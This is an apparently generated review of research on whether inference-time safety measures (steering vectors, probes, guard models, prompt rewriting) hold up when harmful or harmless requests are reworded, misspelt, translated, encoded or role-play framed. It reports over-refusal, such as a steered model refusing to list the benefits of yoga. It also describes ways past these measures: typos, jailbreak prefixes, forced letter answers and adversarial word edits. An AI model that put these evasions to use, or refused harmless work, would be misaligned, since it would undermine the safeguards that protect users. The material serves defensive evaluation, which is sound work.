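# Do Inference-Time Safety Interventions Survive Paraphrase and Format Changes?

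## The interventions, and what it means to reword or reformat a request

An inference-time safety intervention is a safety measure that acts while a language model is running, after training. Some interventions alter the model's internal computation, for instance so that it refuses more often. Others monitor that computation, or the text going in and out, and flag anything that looks harmful. A few rewrite the user's text before the model receives it. Developers add these measures because training leaves gaps. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes the misuse detectors Google DeepMind built for its own models, explains that they are needed because training a model to reject harmful queries does not yet work robustly enough. But developers build and tune interventions on examples written in particular ways, and users write in many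 other ways.

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless but contains an alarming word. The person wants to stop a running computer program, and could make the same request in other forms.

- Reworded: "What is the way to stop a Python program that is still running?"
- Misspelt: "How do I kil a Pyhton process?"
- Translated: "Comment tuer un processus Python ?"
- Encoded: "Ubj qb V xvyy n Clguba cebprff?", with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.
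- Inside a role-play frame: "You are a computing teacher in a novel. A pupil asks how to kill a Python process. Write the teacher's answer."

The safety decision should be the same for all six versions, even though the replies should differ, since a French question should get a French answer and the teacher in the novel may speak in a particular way. A filter that passes the original should pass the other five, and a filter that blocks a harmful request should still block it after the same five changes, at least as long as the model can still tell what the user wants.

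### Tokens, layers and activations

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's vector both information gathered from the tokens before it (attention) and the output of a small network applied to that token alone. The running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

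Chat models also use a chat template, which places fixed markers around the user's turn. These markers are tokens with their own activations, and the markers after the user's text can carry information about all of it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took their measurements there for that reason in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Changing the template changes the tokens at the point of measurement, even if the user's words stay the same.

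This arithmetic does not guarantee that two sentences with the same meaning produce the same activation. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) introduced single wrong-key typos into ordinary prompts for three open models and found that the activation at the mistyped token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The disturbance fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A typo's effect on an intervention therefore depends a good deal on which token position the intervention reads.

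### What each intervention takes in and gives out

A steering vector v takes in the activation h and gives back a shifted one:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards a behaviour and a negative α pushes it away, in the convention that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) follows. The usual recipe for v is a difference in means. With n example texts a that show the behaviour and m example texts b that do not,

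v = (1/n) Σ h(a) − (1/m) Σ h(b)

Arditi and colleagues applied it to refusal, averaging over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and got a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, although steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed vector v depends on the activation h it is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum. Many systems add the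 vector only if a separate check has marked the prompt as unsafe, according to the ACL conference tutorial *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025).

A probe computes a score from the model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, taken at one token or averaged over many. The system flags the request when the score exceeds a threshold. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model doing the same job, with comparable error rates.

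A guard model is a separate model, with its own weights, that takes in text and outputs a verdict or a probability that the text is safe. The text may be a user's request or a model's reply. For agents, *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) defines the input as the task together with the record of actions so far. To compare several guards with different output formats, *RePolicy* (2026) had to convert first-line labels, yes/no probabilities with a cutoff of 0.5, and a three-way scale with a "controversial" grade into a single safe/unsafe verdict, so part of any guard's measured behaviour comes from the conversion rule. A guard's score can also depend on wording. In *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 (safe) and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41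 (unsafe).

An input-rewriting defence replaces the prompt p with a new prompt p' = T(p), which the model answers instead. In the set-up of *AlcaTRAz* (2026), such a defence has access only to the prompt text, so it can be used with a model whose weights and activations are inaccessible. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested an early version in which a generative model paraphrases the prompt. Rewording serves as the defence here because an attack that depends on an exact string of characters may not survive a paraphrase. The paraphrasing also lowered the quality of the model's answers somewhat.

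### Ten ways to change the input

The table orders the changes roughly by how far they move the text the model receives.

| Change | What happens to the text | Does the meaning hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Extra spaces or line breaks | Yes |
| Typos | Wrong, missing or swapped letters | Yes, while a reader can recover the word |
| Synonyms | "Stop" for "kill" | Nearly; connotations move |
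| Rewording | New sentence structure | Usually, but someone has to check |
| Register | Slang, legal prose, archaic English | The content holds, the tone does not |
| Translation | Almost every token changes | Mostly, depending on the translator |
| Encoding | A cipher or code replaces the letters | Yes, for a reader who can decode it |
| Wrapper | A frame such as role-play surrounds the request | The frame adds content |
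| Dialogue position | The request comes at turn five instead of turn one | Earlier turns can alter what it refers to |
| Answer format | The user demands a letter, a table or code | The question holds; the possible answers shrink |

The table excludes negation because it changes a statement's meaning. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes negation among its transformations of true and false statements, along with typos, inverted word order and translation into French and Spanish. But negating a true statement makes it false, so its label has to change too. Similarly, in a safety test, a request to prevent a harm is not a rewording of a request to cause it. Wrappers can also change what is requested, though less. A role-play frame adds a request for fiction to the request for information, so a filter that treats the framed request differently may be responding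 to a real difference between the two.

Changing the answer format can affect whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and found that models refuse less when the prompt makes them answer with a letter, a format that offers no obvious way to decline.

Researchers use different standards for whether two forms of a request are equivalent. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays correct and no needed information is lost; 99.8% of the cases they had judged met this standard. That works for exam questions, but a request for help has no answer key. David and colleagues instead separate edits that preserve intent, as a human reader would see it, from edits that preserve the model's behaviour. In an example they give, a malicious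 prompt with typos in every second word kept its intent but got past the model's refusal training. Intent is the better standard for safety work, because a test that discards every case where behaviour changed would discard the failures it is meant to find.

### Sensitivity to format in general

Formatting can also change a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to safety. Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples and found accuracy differences of up to 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B.

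Swings of that size are no longer typical, but models remain sensitive to such changes. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each group of changes, they measured the drop from the clean score to the score on the worst variant. Word-level noise, such as typos and odd spacing, lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrase caused no drop on average, while stray characters around the prompt caused a drop of 21.6 points. A few quotation marks can therefore do more harm than a new sentence, so the order of the table above does not show which changes do the most damage. The test may understate the effect of paraphrase, though, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and probably tidied the English.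 Each condition also ran only once, so the figures include some random variation.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Across 12 prompt templates on one science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 under automatic scoring of the answer options and 0.005 when another model judged the answers. This is a serious objection to the older results, and it also applies to any safety study that detects refusals by searching for stock phrases. Their human check still raises a concern for safety, however, because for 27% of questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right, even though average accuracy hardly moved.

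*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less sensitivity in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Romanou and colleagues stress that scale does not solve the problem, though the average drop they report falls from 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.7 for the 70B version. Sensitivity returns with long inputs. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same invented facts as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Recall was near perfect in every format up to at least 64,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats.

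### Invariance, on average and at worst

Let E(x) be the set of forms equivalent to a request x. A filter f is invariant on x if f(x') = f(x) for every x' in E(x). Pinneri and Louizos state this condition for guard models, with a verdict threshold of 0.5, so scores of 0.98 and 0.60 give the same verdict but 0.98 and 0.41 do not. Steering produces no verdict, so its invariance is defined by its effect. If b(x, α) is the probability that the model shows the behaviour at strength α, the effect is b(x, α) − b(x, 0), and invariance requires this difference to be the same for every form, within some stated margin. If the model already refuses one wording 95% of the time without steering, steering can add at most five percentage points, so a small effect on that wording does not show that steering failed.

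Invariance alone is also easy to achieve, since a filter that labels everything safe is perfectly invariant. Any claim of robustness therefore needs to include error rates.

Which summary of E(x) to report depends on who chooses the form. Ordinary users choose without regard to the filter, so the right figure is the average over the forms they write. An attacker keeps trying until one form works, so the right figure is the worst case, and a larger set of forms is more likely to contain a bad one. The two summaries can differ greatly. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites earlier work in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower on its worst prompts than on its best. In Sadrieh's own experiments, a single template was rarely best or worst for every example, and the pairing of template and example accounted for 54% of the variation within examples. If safety filters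 behave the same way, which is an assumption, a developer cannot fix the problem by patching one bad phrasing, because the bad phrasing differs from request to request.

Flip rates obscure the same difference. If 100 requests are each reworded ten times, and 30 of them flip on exactly one rewording, the flip rate is 3% of rewordings but 30% of requests. Results on a set of attacks collected in advance are not conclusive either. *AlcaTRAz* states that its fixed attacks represent only an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

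### Counting errors

Suppose a filter sees 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so even a 1% rate can produce many more false alarms than true ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, this filter raises about eleven false alarms for every harmful request it catches. Deployed systems therefore aim for a lower rate. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calibrates its detectors to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations.

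Both figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can stay high while a filter with a fixed threshold makes many errors. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC does not change, but more harmless requests cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed nearly this when developers replaced the model underneath a probe. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the rate back down.

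Rewording a request can make a probe less accurate in a way that changing its threshold doesn't fix. When David and colleagues put about three common typing errors into each message, their probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The scores of harmful and harmless messages had begun to overlap near the threshold, so no threshold could restore both original error rates at once.

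## What happens to a fixed steering vector when the question is reworded

A developer computes a steering vector once, from a set of example questions, and then applies it to every prompt. How well it works on a reworded question depends partly on how much of the vector reflects the intended behaviour rather than the phrasing of the examples.

### From contrast pairs to a changed answer

Most research on steering vectors uses multiple-choice questions that test for one trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example that tests for short-sightedness by asking whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The developer gives the model this question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at the letter each time. Subtracting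 one activation from the other cancels much of the question's wording, since it is the same in both copies. The difference still contains the trait, the letter, and anything else that tends to go with the impatient answer. Varying which letter marks the impatient answer across questions should average out the letter's effect.

The developer then has to turn a few hundred such pairs into one intervention. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compares four ways of doing this, and wording can affect each one differently.

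- Mean difference, the usual recipe, depends on which pairs the developer chose.
- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which the activations vary most. If the example questions differ from one another more than the two answers do, this direction may describe the questions.
- ITI, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, trains a linear probe to separate the two kinds of activation and steers along the probe's weights. The probe can pick up any cue that separates the examples, including an accident of phrasing.
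- ODESteer learns a function that scores activations and moves each activation towards a higher score in several small steps. The push adapts to the input, but the function still comes from a fixed set of examples.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that mean difference worked best on most of its datasets, and most of the studies below use it.

The developer then chooses a layer, either by trying many layers on held-out questions or by ranking them with a score computed from the training activations. Both methods pick the layer that suits the original wording.

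Adding the same steering vector can have different effects on two wordings of a question. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the vector raises this input by 2. If one wording gives an input of 1 without the vector, adding it raises the output from 1 to 3. If another wording gives an input of −3, the input rises to −1 and the output stays at zero. A vector of a given length also changes a long activation proportionally less than a short one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports steering strength as the ratio of the added vector's length to the typical length of an activation at that layer.

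### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyse how the effect of steering varies from input to input. They built mean-difference vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets and applied them to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to the model's preference for the target answer as a function of strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended.

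The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative, meaning that adding more of the vector made the target answer less likely. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable, and they made up almost half of the questions in several datasets. A dataset average can hide this. If 60 out of 100 questions move by +2 and the other 40 move by −1, the average is still +0.8.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the researchers had balanced the training data, a vector often worked better when the target answer was "A" than when it was "B", or the reverse, depending on the dataset. Many vectors also worked better towards "Yes" than towards "No". These differences are in how far the vector moves the model's answer, so correcting the model's initial preference for one option does not remove them.

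The same study also changed the prompt around the question. In one dataset, an added instruction told the model that it believed humans were not watching it, and another told it the opposite. Across datasets, a vector's effect in the original setting correlated with its effect under such changes (0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), so vectors that worked in one setting tended to work in the other. But the effect was smaller on average after the change, and for several concepts it largely failed to carry over. These instructions change the prompt more than a rewording does, because they tell the model to show or suppress the trait. Vectors transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between transfer and the difference in behaviour). Replacing a word with a synonym may therefore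 change the effect of steering if it changes the unsteered model's answer.

### Predicting which behaviours steer reliably

Braun looked for properties of the training activations that would reveal an unreliable vector in advance, using 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two of them worked. The first, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference of each training pair. It is 1 if every pair points the same way and falls towards 0 as the pairs scatter. The second is separability, which the discriminability index measures after projecting the activations onto the steering direction:

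d' = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

If the two means are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d' is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher agreement and higher separability were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. A single direction represents some traits poorly, and adding such a direction helps some inputs and harms others.

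*Sweep Less, Steer More* tested whether the same geometry can check individual answers, by looking at whether the steered answer's activation lay on the positive side of the midpoint between the two groups. For traits with a d' of about 5 to 10, the check almost always agreed with whether the model had given the target answer. For traits with a d' of about 1.7 to 2.5, it did little better than chance, and in open-ended answers its results were inconsistent across models. So d' can help a developer decide which traits to steer, but it can't reliably identify the requests on which steering fails. Neither study tested whether steering traits with a high d' also works more reliably when the question is reworded.

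Changing the training prompts partly changed which questions steering failed on, but didn't much reduce the number of failures. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet performed about equally well on average. Depending on the prompt type, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of test questions. The vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets, but not always on the same questions, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

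Very different vectors can have the same effect because most directions in activation space barely change the output, according to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). If one adds a random vector at right angles to the steering vector, an estimated 86% to 94% of it falls into such directions, and the rest causes scattered changes that don't consistently push any trait. For the same reason, the cosine similarity of two vectors is a poor guide to their effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found a vector that transferred to another dataset without aligning with the vectors built there. On a different model, it found vectors that aligned moderately but had no effect. A developer who rebuilds a vector from reworded examples should therefore compare what the old and new vectors do.

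### Searching for wordings that defeat steering

Le and Le searched for small edits that make steering fail. They tested the four extraction methods on five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, using six sets of yes/no questions about a model's persona. The sets covered religion, conscientiousness, self-improvement, alliance building, impact maximisation and self-awareness, and each had 800 training questions and 100 test questions. They edited the test questions with three established text attacks: TextFooler swaps in synonyms, TextBugger mainly alters characters, and BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. A similarity check rejected edits that moved too far from the original. They kept the vector and the layer fixed.

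Their measures start from the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and

LD(x) = logit of the target answer − logit of the opposite answer.

With two possible answers, the probability of the target is 1/(1 + e^(−LD)), so an LD of 0 means 50%. The steering gain is the part of the LD that steering contributes:

gain(x) = LD with steering − LD without steering.

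Two rates summarise how the gain changes when question x is edited to x'. Directional robustness is the share of tested questions for which gain(x') is positive. Strength reduction is the share for which gain(x') is smaller than gain(x), by any amount. Both cover only questions on which the steered model originally gave the target answer a probability above 0.3. Steering may not have helped on these questions, so the share with positive gain can be low even before editing.

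In most settings, the attacks pushed the steered model's probability for the target answer below 0.3 on more than 60% of all test questions. Le and Le report that average confidence after the attack fell near or below 0.25 everywhere, but their full results range from 0.10 to 0.38, with most values between 0.12 and 0.28. The search stops as soon as the probability drops below 0.3, so every successful attack ends below that value, which partly explains why the averages are similar across methods.

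The abstract reports drops in directional robustness of up to 64 points, but the full results include a 65-point drop. The table below gives the largest drop for each model and the average strength reduction over all 24 combinations of extraction method and dataset.

| Model | Average strength reduction | Largest drop in directional robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 25 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.85 | 45 points |
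| Qwen3-4B | 0.47 | 36 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 65 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.57 | 39 points |

No extraction method was consistently safer than the others, and neither was a larger model. But the claim that steering weakens on nearly every input holds only for some models. If an edit changed the gain at random, upwards as often as downwards, strength reduction would be 0.5. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B are far above that level, while Qwen3-4B is slightly below it. Individual settings range from 0.19 to 0.98. (In the paper's main table, the rows for the 30-billion-parameter model appear under the wrong dataset names. The figures here come from the complete table in its appendix.)

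In many settings, directional robustness was almost exactly 0.50 both before and after the attack. Le and Le attribute this to a floor effect, because steering already worked no better than chance on the original questions and the rate had little room to fall. One possible cause of the chance-level steering is the bias that Tan and colleagues described. A vector that pushes every answer towards "Yes" would help on questions whose target is "Yes" and hurt on the rest.

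### What the unsteered model would have answered

The attack minimises the steered model's probability for the target answer. It can do that by weakening the steering or by changing what the model would have answered without steering.

| | Original question | Edited question |
|---|---|---|
| LD without steering | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| LD with steering | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Steering gain | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Target probability without steering | 0.60 | 0.12 |
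| Target probability with steering | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The steered probability falls from 0.83 to 0.27, which counts as a successful attack. But the gain falls only from 1.2 to 1.0, so the vector keeps five sixths of its effect. Steering still more than doubles the probability of the target answer on the edited question, and nearly all of the fall comes from a change in the model's unsteered answer. The question would also count towards strength reduction.

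Telling the two causes apart requires the unsteered probability on the edited questions, but Le and Le report it only for the original ones. Their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that this omission matters a great deal. Without steering, that model gave the target answer probabilities of 0.80, 0.94, 0.87 and 0.74 on four of the datasets. With the PCA vector, the probabilities were 0.79, 0.94, 0.87 and 0.74. Steering had almost no effect on the original questions, yet the attack drove the probability below 0.2 on all four datasets. Losing such a small effect can hardly explain that drop. Most likely, the attack found wordings that changed the model's answer with or without the vector.

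The choice of strength may partly explain the weak steering. Le and Le set α to 1 for all three methods that add a fixed vector. Tan and colleagues point out that a mean-difference vector has a natural size relative to the activations, whereas PCA and probe-based methods return vectors of length 1 whose strength needs separate tuning.

Directional robustness and strength reduction are better evidence because both rely on the gain, which subtracts the unsteered answer to the same edited question. The large drops on Qwen3-14B are therefore a warning sign, though a smaller one than they appear. The 64-point drop in directional robustness, from 0.74 to 0.10, occurred with the PCA vector on the self-improvement questions. On the original questions, that vector had raised the average target probability only from 0.80 to 0.81, and directional robustness counts the reversal of a tiny effect as much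 as the reversal of a large one. The search also favours edits with a low gain, since a low gain lowers the steered probability too. The resulting rates therefore describe questions chosen to be bad for steering, and a user who rephrases without that aim should see smaller losses.

Some of the edits may have changed the meaning of the question. Le and Le used an automatic similarity score to preserve meaning and report no human check. In a yes/no question about whether the model would endorse a statement, changing one word can reverse the right answer while leaving the sentence very similar overall.

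The study shows that small edits can prevent the outcome a steering vector is supposed to secure. For a developer who cares only about the final answer, that is a problem whatever the cause. But the study does not establish that the vectors themselves stop working. Running the same search against the unsteered model would have helped show whether they do, or whether the edits change the answer even without steering. The questions also concern a model's persona and allow only "Yes" or "No" as answers, so the figures do not transfer directly to refusals of harmful requests.

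### Choosing a layer, and extracting vectors from edited text

In a second experiment, Le and Le edited the training questions and used LayerNavigator to choose the layer. This method scores each layer by how well it separates positive and negative activations and by how consistently the individual pairs agree with the steering direction. The researchers extracted new vectors from the edited questions, scored the layers again, and counted how many positions the top-ranked layer moved.

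The abstract gives 17 layers as the largest shift, but the paper's tables show shifts of 20 layers for PCA on Qwen3-30B-A3B (main text) and 21 for ITI on Qwen2.5-1.5B (appendix). These are averages over the three attacks, so in each case at least one attack must have produced a shift at least as large. PCA often had the largest shifts, though many settings shifted by only one or two layers.

Two distant layers might steer almost equally well, so a shift in the chosen layer does not necessarily reduce performance. Le and Le therefore also searched all layers for the one that worked best and measured how far LayerNavigator's choice was from it. For Qwen3-14B's mean-difference vector on the conscientiousness questions, the distance grew from 1 layer to 15. It grew in most of the other cases too, but LayerNavigator was sometimes inaccurate even with the original text. Its choice for the same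 model's PCA vector on the religion questions was already 14 layers off.

Other results on layer selection are more favourable, at least on unedited text. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer hardly varied between datasets, and used layer 13 of Llama and layer 21 of Qwen throughout. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranked layers by d' alone. In multiple-choice tests, the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83% of the improvement available from the best layer, and trying the top three recovered 97%. Testing several top-ranked layers is therefore an easy precaution. It may help less if the training text itself is corrupted, since the sets of top-ranked layers that LayerNavigator chose before and after the edits often overlapped little. An attacker who can only write prompts could not cause this failure, because the developer normally controls the training text.

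Another possible repair was to extract the vectors from edited questions, since vectors drawn from text with typos and odd synonyms may work better on similar text later. The new PCA and mean-difference vectors recovered some of the lost performance on edited test questions, mostly on the mid-sized and larger models. ITI improved less, and ODESteer hardly at all. Performance on the original questions stayed largely the same, except that PCA declined at later layers of the larger models. The practical benefit was limited because the best layer for the new vectors was often a different one, and LayerNavigator frequently failed to find it.

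### Ordinary paraphrases

Steering seems to hold up better in experiments that don't search for a wording that defeats it. The clearest case comes from unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen a particular text. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct away from such a text and found that paraphrasing the test questions did not change the results on any metric at any steering strength. Vectors built from a paraphrase of the source text still worked, but less strongly.

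*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used steering vectors to make a model choose one software tool over another. With vectors rebuilt from paraphrased example requests, the switch succeeded in 29 of 30 trials on one model, 30 of 30 on another, and 22 of 30 on Llama 3.1 8B, which was already harder to steer. Ambiguous example requests hurt steering more than paraphrased ones did, which suggests that clear meaning matters more than exact phrasing.

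In a third study, *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), rewording did reduce the success rate. The researchers took representations from one set of prompts and inserted them into another. They worried that the two sets were so alike that this amounted to swapping the context, so they repeated the test with phrasings not used to build the vectors. The interventions still largely succeeded, but at a notably lower rate. Averaging over several phrasings when building the vector did not entirely remove this drop.

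None of these three tasks is a safety task in the usual sense, and none of the tests searched for the worst paraphrase of each request. The results are consistent with ordinary rewording removing anywhere from none to a moderate share of a steering vector's effect. The much larger failures in Le and Le come from such a search, and partly from changes in the model's own answer.

### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

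Changing the answer format can matter more than rewording the question. Researchers like multiple-choice questions because the logits measure success exactly, but users mostly want free text. Tan and colleagues relied on earlier findings that the two kinds of answer usually agree. Raj tested this by building vectors from multiple-choice questions and applying the same vectors, at a fixed layer and strength, to open-ended prompts on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

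In the multiple-choice setting, the vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 12 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In free text, a language model scored from 0 to 4 how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, and the results differed between behaviours.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
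| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. The refusal vector could lower refusal but not raise it, even though its results on multiple-choice questions gave good reason to expect an increase. The hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination in whichever direction the researcher applied it. Each behaviour had only 24 prompts per model, and nobody compared the scores with human judgements, so the smaller differences may be noise.

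The problem seems to be the transfer between formats, because vectors built from open-ended answers can work well on open-ended answers. *Sweep Less, Steer More* prompted models to write full responses with and without a trait, and averaged the activations over all the words of each response. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with such a vector raised its hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors built from the last word alone were weaker, and their best layer was harder to find. The comparison with Raj is not exact, because Raj limited the steering strength so that scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests would fall by at most three points.

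Even within free text, a vector's effect can depend on the task it was tuned on. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned vectors for writing styles in one setting and used them for summaries and emails. Second-person narration and structured headers transferred poorly on both models tested. A tweet-like style became much stronger, so a steering strength that suits one task can be too high for another.

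## Refusal steering under rewording, role-play framing, other languages and longer dialogues

The refusal direction is the steering vector with the most obvious safety use. Adding it makes a model refuse more requests, and subtracting it makes the model stop refusing harmless ones. Either use can look precise on plainly worded requests but fail when the same request is framed as role-play or written in another language.

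### How the direction is computed, and at which token

Later studies still closely follow the method Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. It computes the usual difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, separately for every layer and every template token after the user's text. A model with 30 layers and five such tokens gives 150 candidate directions, and the researcher keeps the one that controls refusal best on held-out requests. Adding this direction at a strength of α = 1 moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one, so the later layers process a harmless request much as they would a harmful one. Anyone with the model's weights can also erase the direction.

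The best token to take the steering direction from differs between models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, got their best direction from the last token before the reply in Gemma 2 2B, the fourth-last in Llama 3.2 3B and the eighth-last in Qwen 3 8B. For Llama-3-8B, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used one position for adding the direction and another for erasing it. All these positions are counted backwards through the chat template. If a developer shortens the template's closing markers, the eighth-last token may become a word of the request.

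The template matters less once researchers have the direction, because most studies then add it at many positions. Cheng and colleagues added theirs at every token of the prompt and the reply, and traced how it produces a refusal. In attention, scores determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and values determine what to copy from them. Holding the scores at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by only 8.8% on average, while holding the values reduced it by 64%. Much of this difference arises because the same vector is added to every token and the scores for each position sum to one, so an attention head passes on nearly the same contribution whichever tokens it draws on. In Gemma, some of these contributions favour words such as "forbidding" and "never".

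The wording of the user's request therefore has little effect on the steering vector but a large effect on the activation to which it is added. The studies below suggest that most failures start with that activation.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker refusal under a jailbreak

Safety-trained models often refuse requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering can fix this over-refusal. They also checked whether the steered model keeps its general abilities and still refuses harmful requests, both when these are plainly worded and when they are inside a jailbreak, a text written to get a model past its refusal training.

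They compared five ways of building the vector on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples. The mean-difference method subtracts the average activation on refusals of harmless but alarming requests from the average on compliant answers. A second method trains a probe, a third optimises the vector directly, and a fourth combines those two aims. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes separate directions for needless and proper refusals, removes part of their overlap, and erases what remains of the needless-refusal direction. In the main experiments, the first four methods were also given examples of harmful requests with refusals, to help preserve those refusals.

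For the jailbreak test, Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 published jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 inputs. The table shows the mean-difference results. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that the guard model Llama Guard 2 gave the answers.

| Model | Answers harmless but alarming requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same kind of request in a jailbreak |
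|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Across all 20 combinations of model and method, safety on plain harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 points, and most changes were not significant. Under the jailbreaks, safety fell in every combination, by 5 to 30 points. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell by 19 to 30 points, which Goyal and Daumé report as 35% to 55% because they divide by the unsteered score of 0.55. Partial orthogonalisation gave a somewhat better balance on several models, but it still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety by 25 points.

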